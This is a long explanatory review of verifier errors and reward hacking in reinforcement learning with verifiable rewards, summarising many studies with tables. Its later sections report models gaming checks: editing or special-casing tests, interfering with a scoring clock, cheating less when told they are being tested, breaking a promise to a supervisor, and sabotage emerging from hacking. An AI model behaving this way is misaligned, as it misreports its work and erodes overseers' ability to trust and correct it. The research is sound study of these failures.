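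Fitting a formula that has a ceiling will always produce an estimate of that ceiling, so the successful prediction is better evidence for a ceiling than the fit itself. The prediction depends heavily on the formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same first half of the run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 percent, although the real run was flattening near 65 percent. Part of that gap may come from grading errors, since answer keys contain mistakes and the team's checkers, SymPy and Math-Verify, reject some correct answers.

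The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning computation. Allowing longer responses slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The lower plateau was largely due to the same numerical mismatch between inference and training software that IcePop deals with, so the flat curve did not show that the method was exhausted.

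### Does more computation still pay?

Reports from 2026 often describe a different curve, in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. Meta's model announcement *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports this pattern for both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, along with steady gains on tasks the model had not seen. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that training did not reduce the variety of the model's reasoning, but sixteen attempts are too few to settle that.

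The straight line and the S-curve are hard to tell apart over a short range, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on this scale. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the run on mathematics and code flattened, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so any straight-line trend must eventually flatten, but developers can't tell from the early part of a run when that will happen.

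Further gains would become more expensive even if every tenfold increase in computation kept adding the same number of points. If each increase added 10 points, a developer that had spent $1 million would need to spend another $9 million for the next 10, and another $90 million for the 10 after that. This is why Meta can call its gains predictable while Toby Ord expects further increases in reinforcement learning to become impractical soon. They largely agree about how scores rise with computation, but disagree about whether the next gain is worth the money.

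Of the training efforts publicly described in detail, Microsoft AI's kept improving for the longest. The company reports straight-line gains over many thousands of steps, to 97 percent on AIME 2025, which leaves almost no room for further improvement on that test. But during training, the team raised the maximum response length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. It also restarted several times, sometimes because training had collapsed and sometimes to switch to a better base model. For each restart, it trained the new starting model on about a million successful solutions from earlier reinforcement learning before continuing.

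Those solutions worked better when they came from several strong versions of the model rather than only the last one, perhaps because they were more varied. Longer responses and better models also raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Microsoft AI's long straight line may therefore consist of several curves, each of which would have flattened if the team had changed nothing else.

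## What does a model learn from a verifier that makes mistakes?

The harm from a verifier's mistakes depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to cause them. If the mistakes are random, the policy has nothing to exploit, and even one wrong verdict in five may only slow training down. But if the verifier accepts every output that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to write that word, which can ruin the model even if the verifier is wrong much less often.

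### Errors that strike at random

Suppose the verifier's mistakes depend on chance and on whether the output is correct, but on nothing else about the text. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, a wrong output earns a reward of 1 with probability FPR, and a correct one with probability 1 − FNR. One formula covers both cases:

average reward paid = FPR + J × true reward, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

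Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to outputs it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. If it accepts 20% of wrong outputs (the false positive rate, FPR) and rejects 10% of correct ones (the false negative rate, FNR), correct outputs earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2. The gap of 0.7 is Youden's index, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant FPR drops out and training learns only from the true reward multiplied by J.

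In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model of GRPO and found that the direction of learning depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong solutions eventually disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. The size of J affects only the speed of learning, so a verifier with J = 0.5 should need about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

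They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verifier's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the test problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
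| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning did reverse at J = 0. The claim that noise doesn't change the final result has less support, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards the verifier gives, so the gap in advantage is J/σ. On a problem that the policy solves one time in eight, the gap is 1.58 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. By this formula, false positives should do more harm until the policy is right half the time, and false negatives should do more harm after that.

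### Where "rate, not fate" breaks down

More computation doesn't always make up for a verifier's errors. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with random errors in the verdicts. They substantially increased the number of rollouts per problem, but a gap in accuracy remained.

A drift penalty can also make the loss permanent. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved that with such a penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, because they weaken the reward but not the penalty it has to balance. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but in their model the loss shrinks towards zero as the penalty does, so it matters less for the many developers who have dropped the penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and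 colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, and that part of this may come from training without clipping.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that flipping every verdict in up to 15 percent of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping only 10 percent of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that individual flips create false contrasts between rollouts. If all 8 rollouts in a group are wrong, the model should learn nothing from them, but with a 10 percent flip rate there is a 57 percent chance that at least one earns a reward.

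Even so, some models tolerate a lot of noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also reports results for 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates on programming problems. The best average test score during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5 percent and 0.895 with 30 percent false positives and 40 percent false negatives. It fell to 0.781 only when both rates were 50 percent. These scores are peaks from mostly single runs, which probably makes the noisy runs look better than they were.

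Other models are more fragile. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 percent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were flipped, compared with 76 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The Qwen result is also less impressive given the evidence that Qwen2.5 models have memorised MATH-500 problems.

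A wrong answer key produces a different kind of error, because it rejects the same correct answer and accepts the same wrong one every time. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that earlier studies found such errors harmless because many of the supposedly wrong labels were right. In one set built from a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4 percent were correct. When the labels really were wrong, scores across five maths tests fell by 1.5 points with a tenth of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Real annotation errors in a set of database-query tasks lowered scores by 5 to 12 percent. Rechecking the labels improved results, but changing the training algorithm didn't.

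### Errors that follow a pattern

Real verifiers usually err for a reason, such as an unfamiliar format or a missing test. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such errors into a verifier to compare the reward it gave with the true reward at every step. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps using DAPO, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question.

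The table gives the percentage of 500 fresh questions that each model answered correctly on one attempt.

| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common typesetting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
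| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting answers that contained the typesetting mark also only delayed learning, because the models stopped using the mark and then learned normally.

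Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50, nearly every output was close enough to earn the reward, so outputs in the same group no longer differed in reward and the model had nothing to learn from. Halving the accepted range, to cover only answers above the true value or only those below it, made the results worse, especially for OLMo. The stricter verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model seems to have learned from it to miss in one direction.

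Even a verifier that rejected every answer written in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its text. False negatives do permanent damage when the model cannot avoid them, for example if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended so differently

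Both words earned the same reward, but the models that learned them behaved differently. A model that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start and then did the sum properly. One that learned to write "python" wrote code and made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. In one example, it made up the answer −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They score a batch of outputs with the true verifier, compute each output's advantage, and average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means outputs with the trigger are right more often than usual.

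They then repeated the experiment on OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

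The first two phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers, but only the common one destroyed performance. The model ended up repeating its instructions, which contain the phrase "reason step by step", instead of answering. The rarer phrase faded and did no visible harm. Phrases associated with correct answers spread whether they were common or rare, and performance levelled off below what training reached without verifier errors.

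A verifier with a low overall error rate can still push a model towards wrong answers. Suppose a trigger appears in 2 percent of outputs, always earns the reward and never comes with a correct answer, while the other 98 percent of outputs are right 30 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.314, and the standard deviation is 0.464. Every output with the trigger gets an advantage of (1 − 0.314) ÷ 0.464 = +1.48, while the others average −0.03, so training pushes the policy towards the trigger. The false positive rate is only 2.8 percent and J is 0.97, so the analysis of random errors would predict almost perfect training.

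Whether the trigger takes over depends on which the policy learns faster, using the trigger or answering correctly. An output with the trigger initially earns 0.70 more than the average ordinary output, but the difference shrinks to 0.10 if the policy learns to get 90 percent of its ordinary answers right. A word is usually easier to learn than arithmetic. If the trigger takes over, every output earns 1, learning stops, and accuracy stays at whatever outputs with the trigger achieve. Here those outputs are never right, so accuracy collapses to zero. If they had been right 40 percent of the time, accuracy would have plateaued at about 40 percent.

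Correct outputs also earn the reward, and at the start there are almost 15 times as many of them as outputs with the trigger. If the correct outputs are written in a style that leaves the trigger out, rewarding them strengthens that style and can make the trigger rarer. This probably happened to "let me verify".

The race also helps explain what happened when the flawed verifier rewarded "python" only some of the time. When it did so 50 percent of the time, the trigger had no advantage once ordinary answers were right half the time, and both models trained almost normally. At 80 percent, training was much slower, but neither model collapsed completely. Qwen got worse for about 100 steps and then began to recover.

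The effect of a flaw also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word did it no harm. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse as the smaller models. All these results come from one arithmetic task with deliberately planted flaws, so they show what effects patterned errors can have, but not how common those effects are.

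### Weak tests that did little damage

Zhang studied naturally occurring errors in the MBPP programming tasks. He trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or a much larger set of extra tests as the reward. He ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run. He had registered the main predictions and the analysis in advance, so he could not choose a favourable comparison afterwards.

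The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but they hardly affected what the model learned. On new tasks, the version trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the largest difference he would treat as unimportant. Experiments with two other model families gave similar results.

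The false positives reached their usual rate within the first few steps and did not increase after that. The untrained models were already writing the same wrong programs. Zhang concludes that training was selecting existing mistakes rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. One plausible reason for the contrast with "python" is that each gap in the tests belonged to a single task, so a program that exploited it was no use on other tasks, whereas "python" worked on all of them. The result may not hold for larger models or longer runs, which have more opportunity to find a trick that works across tasks.

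### A more accurate judge can make a worse reward

In mathematics, the usual problem is the reverse, that a rule-based checker rejects correct answers. To test whether a second verifier would help, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with such a checker and once with a hybrid, which sends each answer the rules reject to a small language model to check again. The untrained model averaged 41.0 percent on six maths tests. Training with the rules alone raised the average to 55.0 percent. Training with the hybrid raised it to 57.3 percent but took 25.7 percent longer than training with the rules alone.

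Further training did not close the gap, so these false negatives did more than delay learning. A model can stop using a typesetting mark, but it can't always avoid a complicated answer, because some problems require one. The checker also made errors more often on hard problems, where correct answers are already scarce.

Huang and colleagues then trained the second verifier specifically to judge answers. It recognised more correct answers on a fixed test set and its verdicts were more precise, but it was worse as a reward, and the policy peaked at 55.6 percent. The policy had found patterns that the verifier accepted regardless of the answer, and by about step 450 the reward had diverged from the verdicts of GPT-4o, which served as a reference. A fixed test set contains only mistakes that earlier models made, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new text, and training reinforces whatever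 the verifier accepts. In separate tests, verifiers that gave a verdict directly were harder to fool than those that first wrote out their reasoning.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training of this kind makes a model worse. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct output and also some wrong ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 60 percent of outputs at first and 30 percent of those are wrong, so 42 percent of all outputs are correct. If the reward then rises because the verifier accepts 70 percent of outputs, but 45 percent of those are wrong, the share of all outputs that are correct falls to 38.5 percent.

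Two factors determine whether the share of wrong outputs grows during training. First, wrong outputs that the verifier accepts contribute to the update in proportion to how common they already are, so their growth can reinforce itself. Second, an update that makes correct outputs more likely than rejected ones may also make these accepted errors more or less likely, depending on how the model represents the task. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout training when 10 percent of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30 percent were wrong, and fell throughout when 50 percent were wrong.

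Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer can't in general detect the problem from the training record. Their proof compares two tasks with the same prompts and verifier. Every accepted output is correct in one task, but some are wrong in the other. Training produces the same rewards, updates and outputs for both, because it never uses the true labels. A monitoring program that sees only those records therefore can't tell the tasks apart. The proof assumes that the developer has no other information about correctness. A developer can get such information by reading some of the outputs, but not by keeping more detailed logs of the same rewards.

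### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

If some errors are unavoidable, a developer may be able to choose which kind to accept. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter model has to name the features that caused the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so another program can check all of them to determine which features mattered.

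The model's explanations scored 0.731 before this training and an average of 0.871 after training on the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained it with several flawed verifiers. One checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. This verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

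A verifier that checked only the decision caused a different failure. The model was almost always right, so 137 of 150 steps had no differences in reward to learn from, and the true score ended at 0.714. A verifier with an outdated copy of the rules did no measurable harm. Its scores were too low, but it still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking within a group.

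An optimistic verifier scores outputs too high on average, and a pessimistic one scores them too low. For the same amount of ranking error, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage. An optimistic verifier may reward a bad habit that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples. In ten further runs with other models and software, the padding verifier always did some damage, but between 0.017 and 0.096 points instead of about 0.2. Optimistic errors again did more harm, though how much more is very uncertain.

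They advise choosing a pessimistic verifier when in doubt. This makes sense for errors a model can exploit, but the case is weaker for random errors. Arunkumar and colleagues note that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found random false negatives more damaging than false positives on GSM8K. The J/σ formula would predict this if the models already solved most of those easy problems.

It also helps to know which of a verifier's verdicts are reliable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not, and proposes learning from the rejections. In the paper's measurements, public tests for code caught 82 to 91 percent of wrong programs, while a language model checking its own olympiad answers caught 9 to 13 percent of the wrong ones. With rule-based maths checkers, a model would have to learn from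 the acceptances instead, because those are nearly always right.

### Repairing the signal

If a developer knows the error rates, the simplest correction is to solve the formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (reward paid − FPR) ÷ J.

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the corrected reward is 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a fail, so correct outputs average 1 and wrong ones average 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so it has to be applied afterwards. When the error rates are the same for every problem, the correction has almost the same effect as raising the learning rate. It also amplifies chance variation when J, one minus the sum of the two error rates, is small.

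El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, with gains of up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code. Cai, Wang and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, needed only the false negative rate, which they estimated by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. Their correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 percent with planted errors that depended on the answer's format, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Zhu and Kang found that it failed on wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, even when they supplied the true error rates. Nobody seems to have tested these corrections against errors that a policy can exploit.

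Rechecking rejected answers with a second verifier gives similar gains and doesn't require estimating the error rates. Huang and colleagues' hybrid added 2.3 points. Xu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, and Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6 percent longer. A second verifier can recover correct answers that the rules rejected, but it can't catch wrong answers that the rules accepted, and it may accept more wrong answers itself.

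Finding wrong answers that a verifier accepts requires some independent information about what is correct. Zhang obtained this information before training by running the extra tests on sampled programs. The results predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test sets would remove about half of the false positives.

Moya and colleagues used audits during training to find accepted outputs that were actually wrong. Their method makes those errors less likely, while adjusting the correction so that, to a first approximation, the overall acceptance rate keeps rising as before. They tested it on a small language model that had to replace digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer with the right ending, which the model could copy. Ordinary GRPO reached 99.4 percent acceptance but only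 2.2 percent correctness. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when every accepted output was audited and 95.2 percent when a quarter were. In a large run, even a quarter would be far too many for people to label, so the method needs an automatic check that is slower than the verifier but reliable.

When Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with the true one on every tenth step, runs that would have levelled off mostly recovered. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate, and preventing this required the true verifier on every second step. Even then, in most cases the models kept writing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. The flawed verifier therefore accepted everything, and the models learned only from the steps that used the true one.

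## How do models game verifiers, and what reduces it?

Reward hacking means raising the reward while failing the task the developer intended. Egashira and colleagues planted the flaws that their models learned to exploit, but models also find flaws that nobody planted. Some hacks exploit something the verifier doesn't check, as when a program returns the right output only for the test inputs. Others interfere with the check itself. For example, a model that can edit files may be able to change the tests. Better checking can stop the first kind, but tampering continues until the developer also restricts what the model can change.

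### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used logic puzzles about trains to study gaps in what verifiers check. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that separates the two groups. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

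The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a stored rule. The model passes if the labels come out right. But the answer "train0 is eastbound" also produces the right labels, so it passes even though it contains no rule and the prompt requires one that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes.

Helff and colleagues detect this trick by renaming the trains. They run the model's answer on a copy of the puzzle in which train0 has become t1 and its car has become c1, with the colours and labels unchanged. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because the copy contains no train0. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the copy. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on models whose developers keep everything else private.

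They gave models 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows what happened when GPT-5-mini spent more effort on reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Hardest 250 puzzles solved | Shortcuts on those 250 | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| High | 44% | 59 | 84 |

(The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 at high effort, not 84.) More effort also produced more real solutions, which left fewer puzzles for the model to cheat on. Yet among the hardest puzzles that it failed to solve, the share that ended in a shortcut rose with effort from zero to about 9 percent and then to about 42 percent. Searching longer seems to help the model find shortcuts as well as rules.

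GPT-5 took four shortcuts, whereas the smaller GPT-5-nano took 368, including on 74 percent of the hardest puzzles. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models took none. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, which weakens the comparison. Also, two of the three Olmo models they tested took no shortcuts, although both had been trained with RLVR. The third, Olmo 3.1 32B, had more of this training than Olmo 3 32B and took 13.

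Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. One copy earned its reward on the original puzzles and the other on renamed ones. In the first run, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run the gap stayed near zero, so renaming the puzzles both revealed the shortcut and stopped the verifier from rewarding it.

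Some of GPT-5's shortcuts were written as rules whose conditions listed individual cars. Helff and colleagues think the model may have been trying to hide the shortcuts, but it may just have been following the prompt, which required a rule.

The experiments cover one kind of puzzle, and nobody knows whether the same thing happens in mathematics or in larger training runs. Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still pass the renaming test by writing a separate condition for each eastbound train that describes its cars in full detail, and that answer would be hardly more general than a list.

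### Tampering with the tests

Models that work as agents, running commands and editing files, have more ways to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes an example from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which the evaluation organisation METR published in June 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways, including by interfering with the clock that the scoring program relied on.

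Cheating is hard to count on an ordinary benchmark because a model can pass either honestly or by a trick. Zhong and colleagues therefore made programming tasks impossible to pass honestly by changing the tests to contradict the written description. One task asks for a function that counts certain integers. For one input the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The "one-off" version of a task makes a single expected value wrong, while the "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. The prompt tells the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so every pass breaks the instructions and the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

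GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench, but on only 2.9 percent of those built from LiveCodeBench, whose problems are self-contained. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as recognising a particular test and returning the output needed to pass it.

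These rates measure how often a model cheats when it can't succeed otherwise, not how often it cheats in normal use. The model could also submit up to ten times, with feedback on the tests it had failed. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across all models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Compared with looser wording, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent, while o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all the tests. Both models still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when Zhong and colleagues removed that phrase, so they were probably not just obeying half of a contradictory request.

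### How a few bad examples can spread

*ImpossibleBench* tests finished models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how cheating starts, using a small training task in which it can be measured exactly. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 13 from 2, 3 and 7 (2 × 3 + 7). It can edit two files, one with the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other with the tests. The reward depends on whether the tests pass. A separate program, which plays no part in training, checks the answer against the original problem. A rollout that passes the tests but fails this check is a hack.

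The team first trained eight models directly with GRPO. Only two learned to exploit the loophole, and the other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was available throughout.

The team then prepared those six models in a common way, by training them to imitate solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini couldn't solve a problem, it sometimes tampered with the tests instead. The team followed usual practice and kept every solution that passed the tests, including these hacks, which made up about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 solutions, or roughly 190. After this training, all the models still almost never hacked. But once reinforcement learning began, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B quickly started to hack, and their hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90 percent. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

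In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of imitation examples at 2,000 and varied the share of hacks. When 5 percent of them (100 examples) were hacks, Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time. The same model had stayed below 20 percent after seeing nearly twice as many hacks among 15,599 solutions. For small models, the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number, although the larger set also contained many more honest examples.

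The examples also influenced how a model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, nearly always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered hacking during reinforcement learning, changed the target to a number it could reach. The cheating carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks, where models hardcoded answers to the visible tests. A language model identified those cases, so this evidence is less exact than the evidence from the arithmetic task.

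Hacking can also return after it seems to have gone away. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and Tang in which a policy could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts failed and it went back to solving problems legitimately, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when legitimate solutions earned little reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended with a hacking rate of 99.9 percent and solved 1.2 percent of the problems.

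### How often do 2026 models cheat?

Published rates of verifier gaming in newer models vary widely, partly because the tests differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which agents use software tools, and scripts grade the results. Across 13 leading models, the share of attempts that exploited the grader ranged from zero to 22.3 percent.

The most recent figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a short post (peralice, November 2026). On an unfinished benchmark of environments that tempt a model to take a shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts on average. Nearly all of the cheating occurred in two environments, and the rate was about zero in most of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest average rate, about 30 percent.

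But Fable 5.2's low rate may partly reflect an ability to recognise tests. In one environment where it did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line had almost no effect on the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. On a task from another benchmark, Fable 5.2 exploited known flaws in the grading. It also described some of its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, which at first made the automatic grader's correct verdicts look like mistakes. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

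### Does hacking change the rest of a model's behaviour?

A model that learns to hack its tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to hack, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, including by attempting sabotage.

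Changing the training prompt reduced this spread. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but because hacking no longer goes against its instructions, training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to defy people's wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy as partial, citing later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which the method still led to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

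Outside Anthropic, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports similar effects in open models. Misalignment rose along with hacking in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned about the hacks from specially written documents. Telling models about the hacks in the prompt produced more extreme individual examples of misbehaviour, but some of the runs with documents had a higher overall rate of it. These results make it less likely that Anthropic's result came from a peculiarity of its own models, though the effect was not fully consistent.

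### Doing what the grader wants

A model may game a verifier out of habit, or because it has worked out what earns a reward. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied the second possibility with OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a program that checks answers, a learned judge or a monitor.

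Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a well-known game-playing program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points, hacking its reward without having any concept of reward. A model might also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it considers hardcoding the test answers but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

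This makes reward-seeking hard to measure, since the model's behaviour looks fine whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues got around this by changing what models believe. They wrote collections of false documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

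grader gap = (how often the first copy writes comprehensions) − (how often the second copy does).

The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the user, and zero for one that ignores both. The team put the claims in training documents because a model that reads such claims in a prompt may disbelieve them or suspect a test.

They applied this to several stages of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, without a grader, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to instructions from anyone.

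The model's honesty also depended on the grader. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task requires. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
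| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so they don't explain the 87 percent. Its behaviour changed only when it believed that graders reward honesty. This supports the claim that the model's honesty depended on the grader, and it implies that a developer who tested this model while it expected a grader to reward honesty would get a result that overstated its honesty.

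To check the measure, the team used a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack. Its grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the effect was far smaller in a Kimi model Redwood had also trained to hack. This matched Redwood's view that the Kimi model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

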